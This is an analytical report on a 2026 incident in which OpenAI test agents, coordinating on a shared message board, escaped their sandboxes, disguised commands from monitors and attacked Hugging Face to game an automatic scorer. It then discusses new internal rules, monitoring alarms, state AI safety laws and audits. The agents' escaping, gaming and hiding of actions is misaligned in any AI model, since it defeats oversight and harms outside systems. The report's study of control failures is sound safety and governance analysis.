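OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the second message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

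Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had not obtained legitimately. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its answer.

The agents' reasoning was easy to recognise as a problem. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others. Reading transcripts might therefore have exposed the problem, if anyone had kept up the habit on these tests. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 40,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 3% of them, and someone who opened 100 transcripts at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one of theirs (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

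Noticing the warnings would have been harder in practice. Each transcript was extremely long, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, an agent had at least once disguised the command it was running. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

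Wijk and colleagues cannot explain the human decisions. OpenAI limited their work almost entirely to events from late June to 13 July, and excluded both the earlier training incidents and its own investigation process. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what staff knew and when, with some checking by security consultants the company hired.

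### Who knew and who decided

The evidence is strongest for failed communication. One team saw the message board in late May and responders identified it again on 27 June, but the leaders handling the compromise of 5 July were unaware of the board. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

On-call response staff investigated the June alert. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know what those staff had found. The information seems to have been lost inside the response organisation as well as between departments, so a gap between researchers and the security team is too simple an explanation.

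Better communication might not have prevented the breach. The staff on 27 June knew about the message board and still advised continuing, so the leaders might also have chosen to continue on 7 July. But knowing about the board could have changed how they saw the problem. An agent exploiting a flaw in a package service seems like a reason to fix the service. If the leaders had known that agents in separate sandboxes had spent weeks teaching one another to escape, they would have had more reason to suspect the model.

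### Rules that covered part of the danger

The breach also exposed a gap in scope, though a narrower one than it first appears. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on products, coding work and training runs, and left out a hazardous test of a dangerous model. It treated the test as a way to measure risk and took too little account of the risk of running it. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

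But the framework had already identified the basic danger of a model that gets past its sandbox and monitors. The company also had a monitoring tool that issued an alert in June, and staff on duty to investigate. It seems to have lacked a rule for what to do next. OpenAI admitted that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and promised clearer rules on whom to call and who could stop a run.

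OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be somewhat generous, since the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. More importantly, people had already identified the message board two weeks before the breach. The alert would have helped only if whoever received it was more willing to stop the test than the staff in June had been.

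### Two days from compromise to restart

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff had fixed the flaw they knew about but had very little time to find out how the agents had discovered it or whether the agents could find another. A longer pause might have given someone time to come across the June findings.

Nobody has published evidence of a deadline, or of a manager who pressed staff to restart. OpenAI said in July that its new security controls came "at the cost of research velocity", but it was describing a choice it made after the breach, which does not show how much speed influenced the earlier decisions. Haste is also a poor explanation for the lack of follow-up to the May sighting, because people had more than a month to investigate it.

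The agents' speed is easier to establish. They regained internet access within about a day of the restart and were inside Hugging Face three days later. An organisation that needs a week to pass a warning between teams can cope with many software faults, but it is too slow to cope with one that develops this quickly.

### No published evidence of a lost practice

No published source shows that OpenAI once had a practice that would have stopped these tests and then lost it, so the first condition for a claim of displacement is unmet. Meeting it would require evidence that, for example, staff in 2022 had halted runs over comparable behaviour, or researchers had routinely told the security team about agents behaving strangely. The claim would also require evidence that work on the framework had weakened that practice.

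Safety drills, which OpenAI gave a lower priority in 2025, are the closest thing to a lost practice. In drills, staff rehearse the kind of decision that went wrong in June, when someone on duty had to judge a strange alert quickly. But the drills were part of the written framework, and it is unclear how many OpenAI held or whether any involved agents escaping from a test.

The timing of other formal work is at most weak evidence that it displaced unwritten safety practice. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, two days after agents first reached the internet through the package service. Some employees must have been working on the framework while others were looking at the message board, but nothing connects the two groups.

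Some evidence also suggests that staff were still vigilant. A team noticed the agents in May, and the staff who handled the June alert traced it to its source. They might never have got that far if required tests had crowded out their attention. They failed at the next steps, telling others and stopping the run. Those are also unwritten practices, and a company can lose them even if its staff remain observant.

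A more worrying possibility is that staff let the run continue because it was an official safety test. They may have seen halting it as abandoning work that was valued under the framework because of a concern that no rule covered. This would be displacement if staff had previously been more willing to stop a run. That explanation fits the facts, but so does the simpler one that staff had seen models cheat in tests so often that they had come to regard it as normal. OpenAI calls this kind of cheating a common problem that it constantly works to fix. The engineers Vaughan studied became used to O-ring damage in a similar way, without a framework leading them to.

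### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. That suggests a mistake in setting up the tests, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped partly by finding previously unknown flaws. It is unclear whether staff at Anthropic or Meta saw warnings and let the tests continue, as OpenAI staff did.

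All three companies had safety frameworks, so we can't tell from these incidents whether a company without one would have done better. But the frameworks differed a good deal. Stelling and colleagues had scored Anthropic's far above OpenAI's and Meta's for culture, yet models from all three companies broke into real systems. Three cases are weak evidence, but they suggest a shared cause, most obviously that agents had become better at hacking than developers were at containing them.

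METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. That access would help explain why the agents behaved as they did. Investigators would also need to interview staff and read the messages they sent on 27 June to find out why they let the run continue that day.

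## New rules and the argument about culture, August to December 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a rule that gives staff who receive an alarm about a serious security breach 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. On-call staff had faced this kind of decision in June, when they let a test continue after finding agents on an unauthorised message board. The company made many other changes between August and November, and most of them put more of its safety work in writing. David Robinson, a former employee who had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, argued that rules would not be enough without a change of culture.

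### An unfinished rewrite

The 30-minute rule comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where the company also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. On 28 September, OpenAI reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its publications from 7 October to 9 November, and the company does not seem to have published one by late November.

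Outsiders therefore have to piece together the current rules from the 2025 framework and a series of later posts. Posts are quick to write and revise, which suits a company that is still learning what works. But it is harder to hold a company to a requirement in a blog post than to one in a numbered policy with a list of changes.

The September post concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but the company called that "an aspirational north star". It thought rigorous safety arguments were harder to make for AI models than for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

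On 18 November, OpenAI described three stages in a model's life. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment the company offers it to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement seems optional.

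When the model moves from research to internal use, it gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Before the move, staff test whether the model gets around security restrictions, and replay records of earlier coding work to see how it tends to behave.

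These reviews begin before the release decision at the centre of the 2025 framework. But a review before each move would have done little about the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it and it caused the damage during a test. The changes within the research stage are the important ones for a model like that.

### Paperwork, people and the power to stop

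| Measure in 2026 | What it mainly adds | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule, August | Authority to stop | Staff pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false |
| OpenAI's security reassignments, August | Staff time | Engineers move from production systems to security |
| OpenAI's internal reporting process, September | Channel for warnings | Employees report safety issues inside the company |
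| OpenAI's documentation for training runs, September | Written step | Staff set out the evidence for safety before a run continues |
| OpenAI's Control Room, November | Means of stopping | A central system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order |
| OpenAI's staged reviews, November | Written step and authority to hold back | A model stays at its current stage until it passes |
| Anthropic's training delay, announced in November | Staff time | More people work on security while training waits |

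The two measures that add staff time are the least likely to displace unwritten practice, because they give people more hours for security work that nobody has listed in advance. In August, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security infrastructure, according to one source in a Reuters report relayed by Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. These engineers know how the company's systems behave day to day, which helps a security team. But their old jobs presumably included noticing faults in production, and their remaining colleagues now have more to watch. Anthropic's training delay also freed staff time, though the company directed much of that time to repairing security weaknesses.

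When OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, it was introducing a process for employees to report safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Under the company's disclosure policy, any employee can also propose making an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. The older formal channel was for violations of the framework, but an incident does not have to involve a violation. The researcher with the odd transcripts could report them through the new process, though a decision to publish may come long after the run has finished.

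A new channel for warnings helps only if employees previously had no way to raise them. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees' security concerns had reached executives and the board. Staff had complained that too many people could read internal technical documents, and that researchers often changed testing tools without a careful security check of each change. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks its tools and keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems.

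If the five are right, employees were still giving informal warnings and leaders were slow to act on them. Reuters also recalled a 2023 warning by researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that the Chinese authorities could gain access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI adopted its first framework only in December of that year. If its leaders were already slow to respond to warnings before then, framework paperwork is unlikely to have caused the delay.

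### Robinson's argument

David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, wrote an essay in The Atlantic that the workplace news site People Matters summarised and quoted. He agreed with other people who had recently left that AI companies were "not being nearly careful enough", but he wanted to look deeper than particular rules or new laws, and wrote, "We need to talk about culture."

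Robinson's main complaint was that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next and could not take the care its technology needed. He also criticised "iterative deployment", the industry's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. This is tolerable while the problems are small, but he thought it no longer sufficient for systems as powerful as those the companies were now building. He cited the swarm of OpenAI agents that had operated without human oversight.

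He wanted AI companies to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with slow, careful planning and enough layers of protection that one mistake, which people will always make, does not lead to disaster. He also called for new science, because nobody yet knows how to keep very capable systems under control when they work on their own. He thought Silicon Valley had to learn what it takes to manage a dangerous technology and to build one with care for people.

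An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The spokesperson said the company was also strengthening its safety and security practices for future breakthroughs.

OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer, halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In an August interview quoted by Mowshowitz, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "a good time to slow down" and gave the misalignment of unreleased models as a reason. These decisions were expensive, and a company that cared only about launches would not have made them.

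The pauses only partly answer Robinson's criticism, though. The summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the September one followed another agent's escape onto the internet. He was criticising the habit of strengthening safeguards after something has gone wrong, and the company is still doing that, even if it now does it before a public release. Stronger evidence for OpenAI would be a delay that staff asked for when nothing had gone wrong, because they had not finished checking something.

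Robinson blames the lack of care on the pace of launches, not on the framework he helped to draft. On his account, people with less paperwork but the same deadlines would still rush. His claim, like Jan Leike's in 2024, supports commercial pressure as the explanation. California's attorney general made a similar allegation in a lawsuit, citing 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He was arguing one side of a case, so his description of the culture is not independent confirmation.

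Robinson is also unlikely to oppose written rules, since the nuclear plants and airports he uses as models depend on detailed procedures. He seems to want the procedures along with the time and attitudes that make them work, much as the Michigan hospitals combined a checklist with training and support for nurses who spoke up.

It is less clear whether a single company can choose a slower pace. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed common safety standards, under which a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of ability. OpenAI argued that such standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, and said it had paused its own training without knowing whether its rivals were as careful. Quartz noted that the 2025 framework already lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk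 model without similar protections.

If companies hurry mainly because of competition, one that becomes more careful on its own may struggle to stay careful, and common rules would help. If the hurry comes mostly from habits inside the company, staff could meet those rules as hastily as they did everything else. Robinson's years at OpenAI qualify him to describe the hurry, but they give him less insight into what the company would do if its competitors slowed down too.

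### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) repeated the report and added that the company described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

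OpenAI denied it the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, and added that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to the article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

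Both accounts describe specialists in charge of separate subjects. They differ mainly over whether people who share a head of safety still make up one team. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain may have it, but she relies on the specialists to judge what is worth passing on.

Moving specialists could add to unwritten knowledge or reduce it. Someone who tests models for hacking ability and sits with the security engineers will probably hear about a strange alert sooner than someone on a separate team. The engineers may also learn to recognise alarming model behaviour. In May and June, such contact might have helped the people who had seen the message board reach those in charge of incident response.

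But specialists in different subjects also learn from one another. A biologist who has seen a model deliberately fail a test might recognise the same pattern in the results of a colleague's hacking tests, and could mention it over lunch. The biologist probably wouldn't write a report about it, because it may not seem important until someone else describes something similar. People who work together also know how cautious each colleague tends to be, and so how seriously to take that colleague's worries. A written handover can list the tests and their results but will rarely describe how cautious the testers are.

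If OpenAI did lose such knowledge, the cause may have been a commercial reorganisation before a share sale rather than codification. Such a reorganisation could also increase paperwork, because people who no longer sit together have to write down what they used to say. An outsider who saw more reports and less conversation might then blame the reports, although the reorganisation caused both. It also came after the breach, so it cannot explain why staff missed the earlier warnings.

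### Would a written rule have helped in June?

The June alert is the best argument for putting more rules in writing. A rule to stop any test in which agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages would have applied that day. The responders would not have needed to guess the agents' intentions or persuade a manager that a hacking test had become too realistic. Such a rule also makes a decision to stop easier to defend, as a published threshold does, and it stays in force when experienced responders leave.

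Writing an argument for safety can help as well, because the writers have to say what they are relying on. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, described listing nine ways a model's misbehaviour could lead to harm and writing a couple of pages on why the risk from each was low. He said that working on a real deployment brought out many important constraints, although his group had been studying such safety cases for more than two years. Karnofsky had noticed something similar when he helped write Anthropic's safeguards report. Both worked on the documents they described, so they may overstate the benefits.

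One argument against more codification is that the right rule is easier to write after an incident than before it. Before May, few people would have thought to prohibit messages left in a service for downloading software. The next group of agents may do something equally unexpected, which a rule about such messages will not cover. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A broader rule would have covered more behaviour, but someone would still have had to judge which models were dangerous enough to need it.

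New rules may also change what people do when nothing has been flagged. For example, Anthropic's planned search of its development records may lead researchers to leave transcript reading to the AI monitors. A company could check for this by counting the problems its staff report before a monitor does and seeing whether that number falls as monitoring expands.

### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI's August rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of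 the first sign of trouble.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to determine "conclusively" that the alarm is false. The rule shifts the burden of proof. In June the run continued because nobody had a strong enough reason to stop it, but under the new rule it stops unless someone has a strong enough reason to continue. Before the Challenger launch, as in June, the burden was on those who objected, and Roger Boisjoly was expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

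An hour from first sign to pause would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face. But it is unclear from the wording whether one team can pause a run if the other two object. The research team has the most to lose from a pause and may also know best whether the behaviour is harmless. It would be safest to let any one of the three teams pause a run and require all three to agree before it restarts.

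Whether staff keep to the rule will probably depend on false alarms. Suppose the system monitors 2,000 runs a month and agents break out in two of them. It flags both, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff then receive 22 alarms, of which 20 are false. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 91% of the time. If staff investigate properly and clear 15 of the 20 false alarms in half an hour, the company pauses five runs unnecessarily each month to stop the two real breakouts. That may be worthwhile, but the people whose runs were paused unnecessarily will notice the disruption much more than the benefit.

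The company could respond by making the detectors less sensitive. Suppose, in the same example, they flag only 0.1% of harmless runs but miss one of the two breakouts. Staff receive three alarms, two of them false. The share of false alarms falls from 91% to 67%, which would look like progress to managers, but the system catches half as many breakouts. Staff could also turn the rule into a formality without changing the detectors. If managers track how many alarms staff settle within 30 minutes, "conclusively" may gradually come to mean "probably". Or researchers could classify a new model as slightly less capable than Sol so that the rule does not apply.

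An early test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network controls. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, 日本時事新聞 reported. If the alarm was in the most serious category, staff missed the deadline by roughly two hours. If it was in a lower one, the most serious category was too narrow, since an agent had reached the internet from a supposedly closed environment. Staff may also have decided to stop the run in time but struggled to shut it down.

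OpenAI later changed its system so that work now stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff no longer have to decide whether to stop it. In other cases, Control Room stops the model's output centrally, even if the researcher who wrote the program did not include a way to stop it.

After the September escape, OpenAI investigated the cause and added two independent barriers before resuming its most advanced training on 1 October. In July it had restarted tests after only two days. The August rule contains no condition for restarting, so staff could pause a run, find nothing in half an hour and resume it, and their records would show that they had followed the rule.

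A company could make this harder by requiring a written cause, or the agreement of someone outside the project, before a run resumes. It could also occasionally stage a breach among the real alarms to see whether staff stop the run, which would revive the safety drills that OpenAI made a lower priority in 2025. Managers would have to treat needless pauses as normal and say so to the people who order them.

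An automated alarm triggers the rule, so it would help the researcher with the odd transcripts only if the detectors also flagged a problem. A model that looks up which of its actions are logged has not clearly crossed a security boundary. OpenAI could let any employee start the same 30-minute clock by describing what they saw, without naming the rule it broke. This would lead to more false alarms and some misuse, but the team that saw the message board in May could have used it.

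## Frameworks in law, and what outside assessors can see, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule in a blog post and can change it the same way. Developers are losing some of that freedom over their frameworks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described most AI risk management as voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. These laws mostly hold a developer to what it has written about its own practices. Regulators may now fine a developer if its staff neglect a written step, but they cannot fine anyone for neglecting an unwritten one.

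### What developers must write and follow

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of models used only inside the company. The law sets no capability thresholds or tests of its own.

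A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The developer must also review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

New York's law lists the same ten subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, according to the amended bill in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Under both laws, developers send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state every three months. California lets them choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York a state office must agree to it. That office can also add reporting requirements.

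Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it follows the same core template and adds a mandatory independent audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. They read the audit as covering all the developer's duties under the Act, but DLA Piper (2026) quotes the audit duty as covering only the section on frameworks, which would probably leave out how a company treats employees who raise concerns.

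Signing the European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety framework, assess it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, according to Zhu.

Signatories to the Code are also expected to promote a "healthy risk culture". Examples in the Code include staff who can challenge decisions, reporting channels that people use, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A signatory does not have to match every example. The California and New York laws contain no provision that deals so directly with unwritten practice.

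President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord in Washington on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

| Rules | Outside check | Force |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No required audit; the state receives summaries and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation, since January 2026 |
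| New York RAISE Act | No required audit; a state office receives reports and can write further rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit every year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office receives each update | Voluntary to sign; supports compliance with the AI Act |
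| White House accord | Outside auditor | Voluntary |

### Which warnings the laws cover

California requires large developers to let some employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. It may not retaliate against people who report to the authorities or to a responsible manager. These protections help people who would otherwise have to rely on a manager's goodwill.

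But this channel is for employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and the report must concern a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The researcher with the odd transcripts might not qualify on either count, because she doesn't yet know whether what she saw is dangerous.

The duty to report incidents to the state is also narrow. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the California law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it would probably have to fit the fourth kind. Some agents disguised their commands, but OpenAI was running a hacking test at the time,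 and lawyers could argue about whether that test was designed to provoke deception.

### When a company's own forms define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies help decide what the laws governing them mean. Her main example was the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employers from discriminating but did not say how they could show they had complied. In *Working Law* (2016), she described how companies responded with anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to other companies until every responsible employer was expected to have them. Judges then began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

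Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because part of the law's meaning comes from the organisations it is supposed to control. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. Meyer and Rowan had explained why companies maintain formal structures that have little to do with their work, and Edelman added that these structures can change what a court expects.

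California's legislators skipped several of her steps. They noted in the law that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and made it compulsory. The law also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which the same companies largely create. Anthropic had hoped from the start that its policy would inform legislation, and said in 2026 that the principles behind such policies had done so.

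The statutes are stricter in one respect than Edelman's theory would predict. An employer accused of discrimination could cite its policy in its defense even if managers ignored it. Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its framework violates the law, which discourages decoupling written policy from practice. But a company can still comply by following a poor framework. An attorney general who thinks the framework is inadequate may have little to enforce unless the framework omits a required subject or the company has misled the public.

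A developer therefore has a reason to promise less. Suppose its staff read 200 transcripts from every training run because they think it is a good idea. A lawyer would rather write that staff "may review transcripts" than commit to 200 in the framework, because falling short could lead to a penalty. Staff can then keep reading transcripts without paperwork, but an auditor has no promise to check and may not notice if they stop.

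Two revisions in Zhu's collection suggest how legal duties can affect frameworks. Microsoft had voluntarily promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the legal minimum, and explained that it was aligning its schedule with its regulatory obligations. In June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could lie in a benchmark with general wording about "systemic risk", a term from EU law. xAI gave no explanation, so the connection with the law is a guess. Courts have had very little time to interpret these statutes, so the part of Edelman's theory about judges remains untested here.

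### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic describes how it manages catastrophic risk in two documents. It calls one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary, and says it addresses the legal requirements through public documents that include the other, the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI made a similar division with its Frontier Governance Framework.

A critic could see this as decoupling, with modest promises in the document that carries penalties and ambitious ones in the document that doesn't. In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, for example, Anthropic said it would develop plans for security audits, which it expected to include sample checks of its controls and broad tests by well-known experts. Version 3.0 omitted this, and the compliance framework instead states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the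 revision never connected the two. The company had also withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance framework, so outsiders cannot check its published list of changes against the old texts.

The benign explanation is that the documents serve different purposes. A company needs a fairly stable text to show a regulator, but Anthropic revises its scaling policy often. If Anthropic could be fined over any sentence in that policy, lawyers would probably have removed the most ambitious goals. Anthropic also promises to list the changes when it updates its compliance framework, which California does not require.

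Keeping the documents separate may give the company less legal protection than it seems to. California defines a framework broadly enough that a prosecutor could argue the scaling policy is one too. The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

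Two documents are also weak evidence about daily work, because staff could follow both or neither. An assessor would need to find out which one staff consult when making decisions, and whether researchers or a separate compliance team supply the evidence for the legal document.

### Changes that announcements leave out

Zhu's September 2026 study shows how much an outsider can learn from the texts of safety frameworks alone. He collected 43 versions from twelve developers and counted a change as material if it altered a promise's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who was responsible for it, or what the company would disclose. For example, replacing "will" with "may" counted, but rewording a promise without changing its force did not.

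Eight of the revisions came with the company's own account of what had changed. Of the 392 material changes in those revisions, the companies identified 140, mentioned 134 vaguely and left out 118. Zhu counts the vague mentions as failures to identify a change in his strict measure but not in his lenient one.

Three quarters of the changes to existing promises weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new promises, so a framework can grow longer while its older parts become weaker. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of past progress as an example. The company removed the figure in a revision that it said had sharpened its definitions.

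The evidence for decoupling is weaker than Zhu's main comparison suggests. He found a gap between weakenings and strengthenings on the strict measure, but on the lenient one companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but it isn't clear that they omit them more often.

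The legal duty to justify changes does not seem to have made them easier to find. On the strict measure, companies failed to identify 60% of changes in three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Without such a list, an Illinois auditor who reads only the current text in 2028 would treat each weakened promise as the baseline.

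Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no clear threshold yet. Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention the removal. Staff may still keep the list as an unwritten practice, and an assessor could ask them whether they do.

### How an assessor could look for displacement

To find out whether a new requirement displaced unwritten work, an assessor needs to measure that work before the requirement begins. The new laws offer a chance to do this because companies know the start dates well in advance.

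The most direct measure of displacement is staff time. Suppose a safety team spends 20% of its week on checks nobody requested, and 12% after a new documentation rule. A similar team without the rule goes from 20% to 17%. Whatever affected both teams probably explains three points of the first team's fall, and the rule about five. But people seldom record this kind of work, and timesheets would add paperwork. Hours also don't show whether anyone noticed a problem.

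An assessor could instead search old messages for concerns that employees raised outside the required channels, such as a request for a colleague to look at a strange transcript. A fall in these messages could mean that people had become less watchful, or that they were reporting the same concerns through a new official form, in which case the practice had survived in writing. The assessor would therefore have to count both the messages and the form reports. Staff who know about the search may also switch to phone calls.

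The number of near-miss reports, which describe events that could have caused harm but didn't, can stay steady while danger rises if staff become less willing to report. If they report half of ten near misses one year and a quarter of twenty the next, the total is five both times. An assessor could estimate the reporting rate by planting a known number of odd transcripts and checking how many of them staff report. But staff may resent the trick, and planted examples will resemble behaviour that somebody has already thought of.

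Anonymous surveys reach more people, including those who would never file a report. Asking staff when they last investigated something without being told to would be better than asking whether their company has a good safety culture. Surveys miss people who left in frustration, and in a team of eight a manager can often guess who wrote what. If surveys become a standard way to show a healthy risk culture under the EU Code, managers will also have a reason to coach staff on their answers.

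The best way for an assessor to find out why work stopped is to ask current and former employees what they no longer do, when they stopped and what they did with the time. An answer such as "I moved to another team" would count against displacement, while "I had to finish the risk report" would support it. Memory is the main weakness, since people who disliked a rule may blame it for changes that had already begun. Dated messages can correct some of these accounts. The assessor should also choose whom to interview, because the company could otherwise put forward its most contented employees.

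### A proposal to audit culture

Investigators can use most of these methods only if a company lets them in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that auditors examine a developer as a whole as well as its models. Auditors would have secure access to governance records and to information on how the company divides its computing power, and they could interview staff. They could also choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit when they found something unexpected.

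Under the proposal, auditors would assess safety culture and governance in depth at intervals, because these change more slowly than models. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated systems would monitor faster changes. Assessors would then have the repeated measurements needed to detect a decline. But culture can change quickly when a company reorganises its teams, so reviews may need to follow reorganisations as well.

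Brundage and colleagues warned that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", which is close to what Michael Power had described in British public services. They set out four levels of assurance. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level, and could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now and recommend the second-lowest for the leading developers in the near term.

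An Illinois audit could be much narrower than this. An auditor who finds that a company kept its written promises has done the main job, even if the company's researchers have stopped reading transcripts. The law's requirement to recommend improvements may let a determined auditor go further. Some of the proposal's listed contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, though the proposal recommends strict rules on auditors' independence.

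### Four assessors at OpenAI

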